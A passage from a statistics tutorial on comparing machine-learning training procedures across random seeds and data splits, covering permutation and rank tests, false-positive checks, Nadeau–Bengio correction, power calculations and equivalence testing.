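The permutation test doesn't use the t-distribution. If A and B produce AUCs in the same way, the labels "A" and "B" on the 16 scores are arbitrary. There are 12,870 ways to label eight of the scores A, and in 950 of them the two means differ by at least 0.004. The p-value is therefore 950/12,870, or 0.074. For matched fits, the equivalent test flips the signs of the differences, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* does. Eight pairs have 256 possible sign patterns.

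*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that permutation tests control false positives even in small samples, given suitable symmetry. Colas and colleagues nevertheless advise against them with fewer than ten fits per procedure, because they found too many false positives with very few fits. Their version of the test probably didn't count the real labelling among the extreme ones. With three fits per procedure there are only 20 labellings, and the real one is among the two most extreme a tenth of the time by chance, so a correct two-sided p-value can't be below 0.1. Their test still gave significant results with three fits. An exact test counts the real labelling and so avoids the excess false positives, but it can never find a significant difference with three fits per procedure.

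The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. Its statistic is the share of the 64 pairings in which A scores higher, with ties counting half, which is the same calculation that gives an AUC from positive and negative cases. A scores higher in 49 pairings and ties in three, so its share is 50.5/64 = 0.79. A single failed fit can't dominate this test as it can dominate a mean. But the test measures whether a fit of A tends to score higher than a fit of B, and a procedure can score higher in most pairings and still have the lower mean, as XLM-RoBERTa did because of a few failed fits. Colas and colleagues found that the test can mislead when the two lists come from distributions of different shapes.

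On the eight-fit example, all the tests give similar answers:

| Test | What it compares | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Welch | Means | 0.064 |
| Student | Means, assuming equal spreads | 0.063 |
| Permutation | Means, by relabelling the scores | 0.074 |
| Mann–Whitney | Order of the scores | 0.058 |

The researcher should choose one in advance, because running all four and reporting the smallest p-value would raise the false positive rate.

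No choice of test makes up for too few fits. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) used the Mann–Whitney test to compare a training method with four baselines and found no significant difference in one noisy setting with five seeds. With fifteen seeds, the same test gave p-values below 0.002 against every baseline. Simple paired tests have even stricter limits. If A beats B on all four matched seeds, a sign test, which only counts wins, gives p = 0.125. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* acknowledges this limit in general terms. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six seeds, and with six, A must win on all of them.

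### The probability of outperforming

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Bouthillier and colleagues, proposes a different criterion, based on how often one fit of A would beat one fit of B. It sets 75% as the level at which an advantage becomes meaningful. The researcher pairs up the fits, calculates the share of pairs that A wins, and bootstraps the pairs to get a 95% interval for that share. A counts as better if the whole interval is above 50% and its upper end is above 75%.

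The rule is therefore more lenient than requiring A to win at least 75% of fits. An interval from 55% to 80% passes, although A's observed share of wins is probably below 75%. If AUCs are normally distributed with equal spreads, A wins 75% of the time when its mean AUC is higher by about 0.95 between-fit standard deviations. The lead of 0.004 in the eight-fit example is about one standard deviation, which is close to that threshold.

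Bouthillier and colleagues simulated this rule and two common practices, using the variances from their five tasks. One practice compares a single fit of each procedure, and the other compares averages over 50 fits. In both, a procedure wins only if it leads by at least two standard deviations, which is about the size of a typical published improvement.

| Criterion | False positives, no true difference | Misses, A truly wins at least 75% of the time |
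|---|---|---|
| One fit each, fixed minimum lead | About 10% | About 75% |
| Average of 50 fits, fixed minimum lead | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 fits | About 5% | About 30% |

The first row would look much worse without the minimum lead, because one of two equal procedures nearly always scores higher in a single comparison. The second row looks as it does because the required lead stays the same however precisely the researcher knows the averages, even though 50 fits give far more information than one. Noise sometimes pushes the lead in a single fit above the minimum, but the average lead over 50 fits rarely exceeds it unless the true difference is very large. A t-test lowers the required lead as the standard error shrinks, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer the new rule to a t-test.

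The rule has the advantage of setting a minimum size for the difference, which significance alone doesn't do. But that minimum depends on the noise, not on how much the difference matters in practice. A lead of 0.0001 would count as meaningful for a classifier whose AUC varies by only 0.0001 between fits, although hardly anyone would notice it in use. If the standard deviation were 0.02, a lead of 0.01 would not count, even if it would help many patients.

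## Checks of the tests where no true difference exists

Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.064 in the eight-fit example, but nobody can check whether the test's result was correct because the expected AUCs of A and B are unknown. To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need comparisons where they know whether a true difference exists. The easiest way to get one is to fit a single training procedure many times, randomly divide the fits into two groups, and test the groups as if they came from two procedures. Every significant result in such a same-procedure comparison is a false positive.

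A sound test should find a difference in 5% of these comparisons at a threshold of 0.05, and in 1% at a threshold of 0.01. The same match should hold at every threshold, so the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Statisticians call a test liberal if it finds differences more often than its threshold allows, and conservative if it finds them less often.

The check needs many comparisons. In 100 independent ones, a sound test will typically give between one and nine false positives. With 2,000, its false positive rate should fall between about 4% and 6%. Much of the evidence comes from small networks or simulated scores because training that many large networks takes a lot of compute.

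### Tests that only resample the test cases

Many researchers fit each procedure once and then test the two models on the same cases. A common choice is the paired bootstrap, which resamples only the test cases and counts how often the model with the higher original AUC still scores higher.

Reimers and Gurevych checked this practice with a network that labels words in sentences, for example as names or events. They trained it 100,000 times for each of seven tasks, changing only the random numbers. They assigned half of the fits to "approach A" and half to a second, identical approach, then compared the F1 scores of pairs of fits, one from each half. The bootstrap found a significant difference in 10.7% to 34.5% of pairs, depending on the task.

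On the worst task, a lead of about 2 points was enough for significance, but 5% of the pairs differed by more than 4.3 points. A threshold that allowed for refitting would therefore have to be more than twice as high. On the best task, the two figures were much closer, at 1.2 and 1.5 points.

Choosing the best of 50 fits by validation score before the comparison reduced the false-positive rates only slightly, to between 9.4% and 29.1%. Validation scores were weak predictors of test scores, with rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.42 across the tasks, so the selection removed some poor fits but left much of the random variation in test scores.

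Bosma and colleagues did the same kind of check with AUC, on their retrained detectors of prostate, pancreatic and lung cancer. They used a paired bootstrap to compare every pair of ensembles for the same task, testing each pair in both directions with one-sided p-values. The p-value was below 0.05 in 26 of the 174 comparisons, or 15%. This means that 26 of the 87 distinct pairs gave a significant result in one direction or the other, where a sound test would give about nine.

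A stricter threshold also gave too many false positives, with three of the 174 p-values below 0.001, about 17 times the expected number. When the group compared the individual networks inside the ensembles, 16% of p-values were below 0.05 and 3% were below 0.001.

The 15% figure is less certain than its 95% interval of 10% to 20% suggests. Bosma and colleagues calculated that interval with a formula that treats the 174 comparisons as independent, but the comparisons all came from only 24 ensembles. A single lung ensemble that scored low by chance could do significantly worse than nine others.

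The failure was worse in the simulation by Knopov and Shvai, where the case-only intervals had 53% coverage, meaning a false-positive rate of about 47%. Averaging twelve fits per procedure instead of two left the rate about the same, because the extra fits narrowed the interval as quickly as they reduced the real uncertainty.

### Why more test cases make it worse

The false-positive rate of a case-only test depends on two standard deviations. One is σ, which measures how much the true AUCs of the fits differ. The other is e, the part of the test-item noise that is specific to one fit and so doesn't cancel when two fits share a test set. The test expects the difference between two fits to have a variance of 2e², but its variance is really 2(σ² + e²). If both parts are normally distributed, the false-positive rate at the 0.05 threshold is:

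P( |Z| > 1.96 / √(1 + σ²/e²) )

where Z follows a standard bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.003 and e is 0.006 with 1,000 test cases. Each fourfold increase in the number of cases halves e and leaves σ unchanged.

| Test cases | e | Same-procedure pairs declared different |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 8% |
| 4,000 | 0.003 | 17% |
| 16,000 | 0.0015 | 38% |
| 64,000 | 0.00075 | 63% |

With 64,000 cases, the test is very good at detecting that one finished model is slightly better than another. This is useful to a buyer choosing between the two models, but it does not show a researcher whether the method used to build one is better than the method used to build the other.

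The formula also implies that the problem is mild when real differences between fits are small. In Keller Jordan's image classifier, only about 5% of the variance in test accuracy reflected such differences, so a case-only test would give false positives about 6% of the time. The cancer detectors were tested on patients from other hospitals, and fits tend to differ more on such data.

### Why the X-ray intervals looked wide enough

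These results seem to conflict with the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, in which the spread of AUCs across refits was narrower than the DeLong interval for a single model. But that interval includes noise from the sampling of test cases, which mostly cancels when two models share a test set.

If one model's AUC has a standard error of 0.022 on a test set of 200 positives and 200 negatives, its 95% interval is 0.086 wide. If the AUCs of 50 refits on this test set have a standard deviation of 0.008, they will cover a range of about 0.036, less than half the width of the interval.

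When two of those refits are compared with a paired test, and the test-item noise in their AUCs has a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is 0.022 × √(2 × 0.05), or 0.007, so any lead above 0.014 counts as significant. The difference between two refits has a standard deviation of 0.008 × √2, or 0.011, so about 23% of pairs will show a lead above 0.014, even though all the refits lay well inside the single-model interval.

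Zech and colleagues concluded that researchers can use the standard tests, and this may still be nearly right for their smaller test set of 792 images. Real differences between fits accounted for at most about 18% of the variance in pneumonia AUC on that set, which would raise a paired test's false-positive rate to about 8%. The full set of 22,433 images has far less case noise, so the rate there could be much higher.

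### Tests that compare groups of fits

Tests that treat each fit as one observation produce far fewer false positives. Reimers and Gurevych took 25 fits from each half of their collection and compared the two groups with Welch's t-test. Depending on the task, 4.6% to 5.2% of the comparisons were significant. A paired test based on ranks gave 4.7% to 5.0%. On the same networks and tasks, the case-only test had produced false positives up to a third of the time.

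Checking a permutation test by retraining models was impractical, so Bosma and colleagues used simulated scores instead. They drew scores for 300 positive and 700 negative cases from fixed distributions, which gave an AUC of about 0.91, and treated each set of scores as one model fit. They compared ten fits with ten others, 30,000 times. The test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 1,418 comparisons (4.7%) and below 0.01 in 1.0%.

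The simulation is weaker evidence than the check with real networks. The simulated fits differed only because each had its own random sample of cases, so they were independent by construction. The simulation confirms that the test works on independent scores, but whether real fits are independent depends on how the researcher produced them.

The two-level bootstrap, which resamples fits and cases together, can produce far too many false positives when there are few fits. Knopov and Shvai explain why with an extreme case in which noise from the test cases is negligible and procedures A and B have two fits each. The 95% interval then runs from the smallest to the largest difference between a fit of A and a fit of B, so it excludes zero whenever both fits of one procedure beat both fits of the other. If the procedures are equal, the six possible rankings of A and B fits are equally likely, and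 two of them place both fits of one procedure above both fits of the other, so the false-positive rate is one in three.

When the simulation included some test-item noise, the intervals missed the true difference less often, but still too often. With a between-fit standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.95 between different fits' scores for the same case, they missed it 27.5% of the time with two fits per procedure and about 10% of the time with five.

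Even a perfect result in a same-procedure comparison applies only to what the researcher varied. All the fits by Reimers and Gurevych used the same split and settings, so their 5% result doesn't support claims about other splits or a new tuning search. A choice that is fixed across both groups affects them equally, so the check can't reveal its effect.

In the earlier example of procedures tuned once each, fits from the same tuning search had a correlation of 0.3. Suppose a researcher tunes one procedure twice, fits it five times with each result, and compares the two groups with a t-test. At that correlation, about 23% of such comparisons will be significant. With 100 fits in each group, the figure rises to about 76%, because more fits shrink the test's standard error but not the chance difference between the two searches. To detect these false positives, a check for a claim about the whole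 recipe has to give each group its own tuning search.

### Refitting on overlapping splits

Redrawing the split for every fit avoids dependence on one split, but all the splits come from the same cases, so the training sets overlap, and so do the test sets. An ordinary paired t-test wrongly treats the resulting differences as independent.

Statisticians call this the resampled t-test. Dietterich found in his 1998 comparison of tests that it too often produced a significant difference between equally good algorithms, and he advised researchers never to use it. A researcher can make almost any difference significant by drawing more splits, which requires only more computing time.

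Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction. Suppose a researcher fits A and B on each of J random splits and records the difference between their scores each time. Each difference has variance V, and any two have correlation ρ because their splits overlap. The correction follows in four steps:

1. The mean of the J differences has variance V × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. This is the formula for fits that share a frozen choice, written another way.
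2. The sample variance s² of the differences is too small on average, because it misses whatever they have in common. Its expected value is V × (1 − ρ).
3. Dividing the first expression by the second gives 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). The squared standard error of the mean should therefore be s² × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)]. The ordinary t-test uses only the 1/J.
4. The data don't reveal ρ, so it needs an approximation. If the result for a test case depends on the size of the training set but not on which cases are in it, two splits are correlated only through the test cases they share. On average, that share is n_test/(n_test + n_train). Using it for ρ turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into n_test/n_train.

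The corrected statistic, with J − 1 degrees of freedom, is:

t = d̄ / √[ s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train) ]

where d̄ is the mean difference. At an 80/20 split, n_test/n_train is 0.25. With eight splits, the correction replaces 0.125 with 0.375, which is three times as large, so t shrinks by a factor of √3, or 1.73. With 100 splits it replaces 0.01 with 0.26, and t shrinks by a factor of 5.1.

The table applies both versions to a mean difference in AUC of 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits.

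| Splits | Ordinary t | p | Corrected t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.26 | 0.058 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 3.58 | 0.002 | 1.46 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 8.00 | below 0.0001 | 1.57 | 0.12 |

The ordinary t grows without limit as the researcher adds splits. The corrected t cannot exceed 1.6 here because it accounts for the fact that every split reuses the same patients.

To check the correction, Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000. They compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour method that they had weakened until the two were about equally accurate. With 15 splits and a threshold of 0.10, the ordinary resampled t-test gave false positives at a rate they call "ridiculously high". In the wider set of simulations, the corrected test's false positive rate was about right or slightly low. Using more than 15 splits added little power,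 as the formula suggests.

They also tried Dietterich's own alternative, which splits the data in half, trains on each half and tests on the other, and repeats this five times. It kept false positives roughly under control but was the least likely of the methods to detect a real difference.

Two splits also share training cases, and if that makes their results more alike than step 4 assumes, the corrected test is still too liberal. If ρ is smaller than assumed, the test is too cautious. The derivation also assumes a measure that averages over single test cases, as accuracy does, but AUC averages over pairs of cases. The approximation should still apply to AUC if every test set contains the same number of positives, because AUC is also an average of placement values.

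When two procedures, A and B, are compared, the correction applies to paired differences from fitting both on the same splits. Nadeau and Bengio give no version for Welch's test on two lists from separate splits. Someone who redraws splits should therefore fit A and B on the same ones and analyse the differences.

### Equal classifiers on brain scans

The problem is still common in practice. *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, by Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, studied repeated cross-validation on three collections of brain scans, using classifiers to identify Alzheimer's disease, autism, or a child's sex.

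One study built pairs of equally good classifiers from a single model. In each round it trained a logistic regression, then added a small random vector to the coefficients to make one classifier and subtracted the same vector to make the other. A paired t-test compared the accuracies over all the folds and repetitions. The study ran the experiment 100 times for each combination of folds (from 2 to 50) and repetitions (from 1 to 10).

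More repetitions made the equal classifiers more likely to appear significantly different. On the scans of children, the share of significant results rose by an average of 49 percentage points between one repetition and ten. Increasing the folds from two to 50 added another 7 points. The corrected t-test gave higher p-values than the ordinary one, but its p-values still depended on the number of folds and repetitions. In the Alzheimer's data, they were lowest with many repetitions.

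These percentages may include detections of real differences as well as false positives. Each experiment used one random vector throughout, and adding it may have damaged the classifier more than subtracting it did. The two classifiers would then have had slightly different accuracies in that experiment, even though neither direction had an advantage on average. A test that detected this difference wasn't entirely wrong, so it is hard to say how much of the corrected test's remaining sensitivity was a fault. The jump of 49 points is more clearly a fault, because repeating cross-validation on the same 1,000 children adds very little information about which classifier is better.

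Jafrasteh and colleagues also tried DeLong's test and McNemar's test, which is based on the cases that only one of the two classifiers gets right. Both tests use each case once, after a single round of cross-validation, and their results depended less on the number of folds. But neither accounts for chance variation between fits, which the cancer detectors illustrate, so both can give too many false positives.

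The choice of set-up also mattered for real classifiers. On the children's scans, the group compared ten pairs of common algorithms, using four tests and 25 cross-validation set-ups for each pair. Every pair differed significantly in at least one of the 100 combinations of test and set-up, but none did in all of them.

### Fits nested inside data draws

Researchers who want to vary both the data and the seed often run several seeds for each draw of the data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used this design in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to study how much outside auditors need to know about an AI system. In one task, they measured the AUC of a probe, a small network that had to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie.

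Each configuration had 64 runs, from eight data seeds and eight probe seeds for each data seed. The data seed determined which statements went into the training and test sets and which replies the probe trained on. The probe seed changed only the initial weights and the dropout. The eight fits with the same data seed share all their data, so an easy test set raises all eight AUCs.

Goyal and colleagues therefore averaged the eight AUCs within each draw and calculated a t interval from the eight averages, with seven degrees of freedom. Treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the interval narrower by a median factor of 2.1 across their 1,120 configurations.

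The factor can be explained using the median standard deviations, which were 0.0071 between data draws and 0.0081 between probe seeds. If the eight data-draw averages have a standard deviation of 0.0071, the standard error of their mean is 0.0071/√8, or 0.0025, and the 95% interval is ±0.0059. For a configuration with exactly these two standard deviations, treating the 64 runs as independent would give about ±0.0026.

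With only one probe seed per draw, the standard error would have been about 0.0037 instead of 0.0025. Even unlimited probe seeds would only have reduced it to 0.0023. Using the same 64 runs for 64 independent data draws, with one probe seed each, would have reduced it to about 0.0013.

In the lie-detection task, even the eight draws were not fully independent, because each one redivided the same 482 statements into 337 for training and 145 for testing. Nadeau and Bengio's formula, which applies to the score of one algorithm as well as to differences, would make the interval about 2.1 times wider again. The published interval describes how much the AUC changes when someone redivides this dataset, but it is probably too narrow for a claim about new statements. In another task, detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's answers, Goyal and colleagues generated new test points and retrained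 the audited models for every data seed, so those eight draws were separate.

### Count the independent units, not the scores

The sample size in a t-test should be the number of independent units, not the number of scores. Two scores belong to separate units only if everything the claim treats as variable was drawn anew for each. The same set of fits can therefore contain many units for a narrow claim but few for a broad one.

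| Results for one procedure | Scores | Claim | Independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fit, tested on 5,000 cases | 5,000 case results | The average over seeds | 1 fit |
| Eight fits on one split, with five saved versions of each | 40 | The average over seeds on this split | 8 fits |
| One tuning search, then 100 fits | 100 | The whole recipe, including tuning | 1 search |
| Eight data draws with eight seeds on each | 64 | The average over data and seeds | 8 draws, if they don't overlap |
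| Ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation | 100 | New data of this kind | 1 collection of cases |

When a unit has several scores, the researcher should average them and test the averages. If A and B each have eight separate data draws with eight seeds per draw, Welch's test compares two sets of eight averages and has at most 14 degrees of freedom. Entering all 128 scores would raise that maximum to 126. If A and B share the eight draws, the paired test uses eight differences and has seven degrees of freedom. The correction for overlap also applies if the shared draws come from one pool.

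A design with only one unit provides no estimate of the variation between units. Someone who tuned each procedure once can either limit the claim to the settings the search found or run more searches.

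## How many fits are enough, and what a non-significant result means

With eight fits of each procedure, A's mean AUC was 0.004 higher than B's, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.064. Either the procedures are equally good on average, or they differ and eight fits were too few to show it. Before the experiment, a researcher can calculate how many fits would make the second explanation unlikely.

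### The number of fits for a given difference

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Suppose A and B have the same between-fit standard deviation s, and the researcher wants 80% power for a true difference Δ in expected AUC. The number of fits follows in four steps:

1. With n fits of each procedure, the difference between the two means has a standard error of s√(2/n).
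2. At a threshold of 0.05, the test declares a difference if the observed lead is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Statisticians write this number as z_α/2, where α is the threshold.
3. The observed lead varies around Δ. It passes the cut-off 80% of the time if Δ lies 0.84 standard errors above it. This number is z_β, where β is the probability of missing the difference, here 20%.
4. Δ therefore has to equal (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n). Solving for n gives the formula:

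n = 2s²(z_α/2 + z_β)² / Δ²

If s and Δ are both 0.004, they cancel, and n is 2 × 7.85 = 15.7, or 16 fits of each procedure. The formula treats s as known, but a t-test uses an estimate of s from the fits, which raises the number to 17.

| True difference in AUC (s = 0.004) | Fits per procedure, formula | With small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.004 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.002 | 63 | 64 |
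| 0.001 | 252 | 253 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of fits needed because the formula divides by Δ². Higher power also requires more fits. For 95% power, 1.645 replaces 0.84 in the formula, which raises the number of fits from 16 to 26.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book on training language models by rewarding good answers, gives the same formula. If the standard deviation between runs, s, is 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. s must be measured across separate training runs, not across saved versions of one run.

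*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses the formula to plan repeated evaluations of AI agents. It calculates that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a gain of 2 points with 80% power. But those runs repeat the evaluation without retraining anything, so nine could be far too few for comparing two training procedures.

The researcher also has to choose Δ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using the smallest improvement the researcher would care about. The improvement seen in the first few fits is a poor substitute because luck may have inflated it.

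### What eight fits can detect

If the true difference is 0.004 and the standard deviation is 0.004, a t-test on eight fits of each procedure has a power of about 46%, so the researcher in the example was slightly more likely to miss such a difference than to find it. With the same standard deviation and number of fits, the test would detect a difference of 0.008 about 96% of the time, but one of 0.002 only about 15% of the time.

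Simulations by Colas and colleagues agree with these figures. For a true difference of one standard deviation, Welch's test had a power of 27% with five runs per algorithm, 55% with ten and 86% with 20. For half a standard deviation, they recommend about 100 runs, well above the 64 in the table. They tested 50 runs, which gave a power of 69%, and 100 runs, which gave 94%, but nothing in between.

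Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. With eight fits per model and a standard error of 0.002, the observed AUC difference has to exceed about 0.0043 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.004, nearly every significant result will overstate it.

### Why a missed difference is not equality

A non-significant result doesn't show that two procedures are equally good, because it can also come from too few fits. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test with two runs per algorithm detected a true difference of one standard deviation just 4.5% of the time. Under those conditions, a team that fitted an old and a new procedure twice each would usually get a non-significant result even if the new one were a full standard deviation worse. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* makes the same point about clinical trials: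 removing participants makes a non-significant result more likely, but it doesn't make the groups more equal.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it. An observed lead of 0.004 for A would be even less surprising if A were truly better by 0.004 than if the procedures were equal.

*Replication of null results* points out that a study with 80% power still misses a real effect of the assumed size 20% of the time, and that a non-significant result is more ambiguous when power is lower. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which examines language models trained on their own outputs, tells researchers to state the power whenever a comparison finds no significant difference.

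*Procedural Adversarial Learning* estimates the power of its own five-seed comparison, which found no significant difference. If a baseline's worst result were 1.5 times as bad as the new method's, the test would have had a 33% chance of detecting this with five seeds, 69% with ten, and 84% with fifteen. The real power may have been lower, because the calculation resamples values from the five observed seeds, which tends to understate the noise.

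The choice of 1.5 matters because calculating the power for the difference the experiment found would add nothing. That power depends almost entirely on the p-value, so a result at exactly p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

### Testing for equivalence

Unlike an ordinary t-test, an equivalence test assumes that the procedures differ by a meaningful amount unless the fits provide enough evidence that they don't. The method comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original.

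The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, often shortened to TOST. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes it for ordinary t-tests. For AUC, with d as the observed difference between the means and SE as its standard error, the steps are:

1. Before the experiment, choose an equivalence margin δ, a difference in AUC too small to matter in practice.
2. Test the hypothesis that A is worse than B by δ or more, using t = (d + δ)/SE.
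3. Test the hypothesis that A is better than B by δ or more, using t = (d − δ)/SE.
4. Declare the procedures equivalent within δ if both p-values are below 0.05.

The false-positive rate stays at about 5% even with two tests, because both must be significant and the true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once.

The eight-fit example has a difference of 0.004, a standard error of 0.00198 and 13.6 degrees of freedom.

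| Margin | Is A worse by the margin or more? | Is A better by the margin or more? | Equivalent within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | t = 7.07, p < 0.001 | t = −3.03, p = 0.005 | Yes |
| 0.005 | t = 4.55, p < 0.001 | t = −0.51, p = 0.31 | Not shown |

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answers. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that both one-sided tests are significant at the 0.05 level exactly when this interval lies entirely within the margin. The confidence level is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end. Here the interval is 0.004 ± 1.76 × 0.00198, or 0.0005 to 0.0075, which lies between −0.01 and 0.01 but not between −0.005 and 0.005.

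A and B are therefore not significantly different at the 0.05 threshold, and their AUCs are equivalent within 0.01. It is still unclear whether they are equivalent within 0.005, because A could be better by 0.007. More fits might settle this.

A difference can also be significant but negligible. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for a language model on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Over 25 matched pairs of runs, accuracy differed by 0.0040, with a 90% interval from 0.0028 to 0.0052. The learning rate clearly affected accuracy, but the whole interval was well within a margin of 0.01. On a second task, classifying the tone of sentences, the interval ran from 0.0067 to 0.0101, extending 0.0001 past that margin.

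That near miss shows why the margin must be chosen before seeing the interval. In the eight-fit example, a researcher who saw the interval first could guarantee success by picking a margin of 0.008. Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change the practical decision. If only a difference in one direction would change the decision, one of the two tests is enough. A hospital willing to switch to a cheaper procedure B only needs to show that A isn't better by the margin or more.

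### Why two fits could not show equality

Knopov and Shvai developed their method after an experiment that had almost no chance of succeeding. Knopov had compared two ways of training a network that classifies images and detects those unlike its training data. The score was the average AUC for distinguishing familiar images from those in five unfamiliar collections. Two runs of the standard method scored 0.6998 and 0.7047, and two runs of the alternative scored 0.7003 and 0.7155.

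The alternative's AUC was 0.0056 higher. The equivalence margin was 0.01, because a smaller gain would not justify the more complicated method. The equivalence test gave p = 0.33, with a 90% interval from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the range from −0.01 to 0.01.

The pooled standard deviation was 0.0080, so with two runs per method the standard error was also 0.0080. With two degrees of freedom, the 90% interval extends 2.92 standard errors, or 0.023, either side of the observed difference. At that width, the equivalence test would have failed even if the two means had been identical. The test could show equivalence only if the runs of each method scored unusually close together, which happened in 2.6% of simulations with this much variation and no true difference.

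The number of fits needed for an equivalence test has its own formula. If the true difference is zero:

n = 2s²(z_α + z_β/2)² / δ²

Each test is one-sided, so z_α is 1.645. The observed difference can fall outside the margin on either side, so each side gets half of the 20% chance of failure, and z_β/2 is 1.28. With a standard deviation of 0.0080 and a margin of 0.01, this gives 10.9 runs per method. The small-sample correction raises this to 12, and simulations with 12 runs per method gave a power of 81%.

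| Margin | Runs per method for 80% power, if the methods are truly equal |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45 |
| 0.0075 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.015 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 5 |

The correction gives four runs in the last row, but Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five because the formula is unreliable below that.

Equivalence is easiest to show when the true difference is zero. If the true difference were 0.0056, as observed, 12 runs would give only 36% power, and 80% power would take about 42. The number of runs needed rises further as the true difference approaches the margin. Suppose procedures A and B have a standard deviation of 0.004 and the margin is 0.005. If they are equal, 12 fits of each are enough, but if A is truly better by 0.004, the researcher would need about 200 of each.

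The figure of 12 is rough because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from two pairs of runs. Given that uncertainty, the right number could be anywhere from four to several hundred, or thousands if the two methods vary by different amounts. Knopov also chose the margin during the analysis rather than beforehand, so Knopov and Shvai present the case as an illustration.

### The check on 1,000 fits

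To test the formula on real networks, Knopov and Shvai used the 1,000 fits of one small image classifier. They drew two separate groups of fits at random, ran the equivalence test, and repeated this 5,000 times for each group size. Because both groups came from the same procedure, there was no true difference between them, and every failure to show equivalence was a false negative.

The measure was accuracy, not AUC, with a standard deviation of 0.0136. For a margin of 0.0173, the formula requires 12 fits per group and predicts a power of 82.6%, but the actual power was 79.4%. For a margin of 0.01, it requires 33 fits per group, which gave a power of 79.9%.

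The formula was less accurate for very small groups, but it erred on the safe side by underestimating how often the test would succeed. At the wider margin with five fits per group, it predicted a success rate of 12%, and the actual rate was 38%. A minority of these fits score much worse than the rest, and small groups often include none of these low-scoring fits, which makes the scores look less variable than they are.

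Knopov and Shvai also added exactly the equivalence margin to one group's values, so any finding of equivalence would be an error. The highest error rate in any setting was 5.5%, close to the intended 5%.

### Estimating the standard deviation from a pilot

Both formulas need a value for s. Researchers who have no earlier results can estimate it from a pilot, a small first set of fits used only for planning. *How Many Random Seeds?* shows that a pilot can underestimate s and lead researchers to plan too few seeds. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and the difference to detect is 0.9. A one-sided test needs 17 seeds per algorithm for 80% power. A pilot of five seeds can easily give a standard deviation of 0.6, and the researcher would then plan only seven seeds per algorithm, which give just under 50% power.

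The same tutorial works through a pilot study comparing two versions of an algorithm that teaches a simulated robot to run. With five seeds for each version, the difference had p = 0.1. By the tutorial's calculation, five seeds had a 51% chance of missing a difference this large, and ten would reduce that chance to 19%. A new comparison with ten seeds for each version found a significant difference.

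Those power figures also assume a one-sided test. With the usual two-sided test, ten seeds would have given about 69% power, and reaching 80% would have taken about 13 seeds. The calculation used the difference seen in the pilot as the difference to detect, so it would have given too few seeds if the pilot had overestimated the true difference.

The tutorial recommends at least 20 pilot seeds and then more runs than the formula prescribes. This is sound advice, but many of the experiments being planned would have fewer than 20 runs. Knopov and Shvai used their 1,000 fits to test a method with a smaller pilot. They calculated n from a pilot of five fits per group, then ran the equivalence test on fresh fits.

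Power was well below the intended 80% when the sample-size formula used the variance estimated from the pilot. About two thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small. One reason is that a variance estimated from a few fits is more often below the true value than above it. The other is that a minority of fits are bad, and a pilot of ten fits in total has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

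The remedy is to use an upper confidence bound for the variance in the formula. Knopov and Shvai used an 80% bound, which multiplies this pilot's estimated variance by about 1.7.

| How the number of fits was chosen | Power, margin 0.0173 | Power, margin 0.01 | Average total fits, margin 0.0173 | Average total fits, margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation known | 79% | 80% | 24 | 66 |
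| Pilot estimate | 66% | 60% | 34 | 77 |
| Upper bound from the pilot | 80% | 78% | 50 | 121 |

The totals cover both groups and include the pilot. Using the 80% upper bound on the variance largely restored the power, but required about one and a half times as many fits as using the plain estimate. The bound covered the true variance in only 61% of the pilots, again because of the bad fits. These results come from one collection of fits, two margins and a true difference of zero, so other procedures may need a larger allowance.

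### When fits are expensive

Someone who can't run 17 fits of each procedure can try to reduce s instead. Verma reports that storing a model's weights in a lower-precision format reduced the standard deviation between runs to about a third, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about seven. But this changes the procedure, so it only helps if the low-precision version is the one you want to evaluate.

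Adding test cases can have a similar effect without changing the procedure. Suppose the test-item noise specific to each fit makes up three quarters of the variance when s is 0.004. A test set four times as large would cut that part to a quarter and lower s to about 0.0026. The number of fits needed to detect a difference of 0.004 would fall from 17 to about eight.

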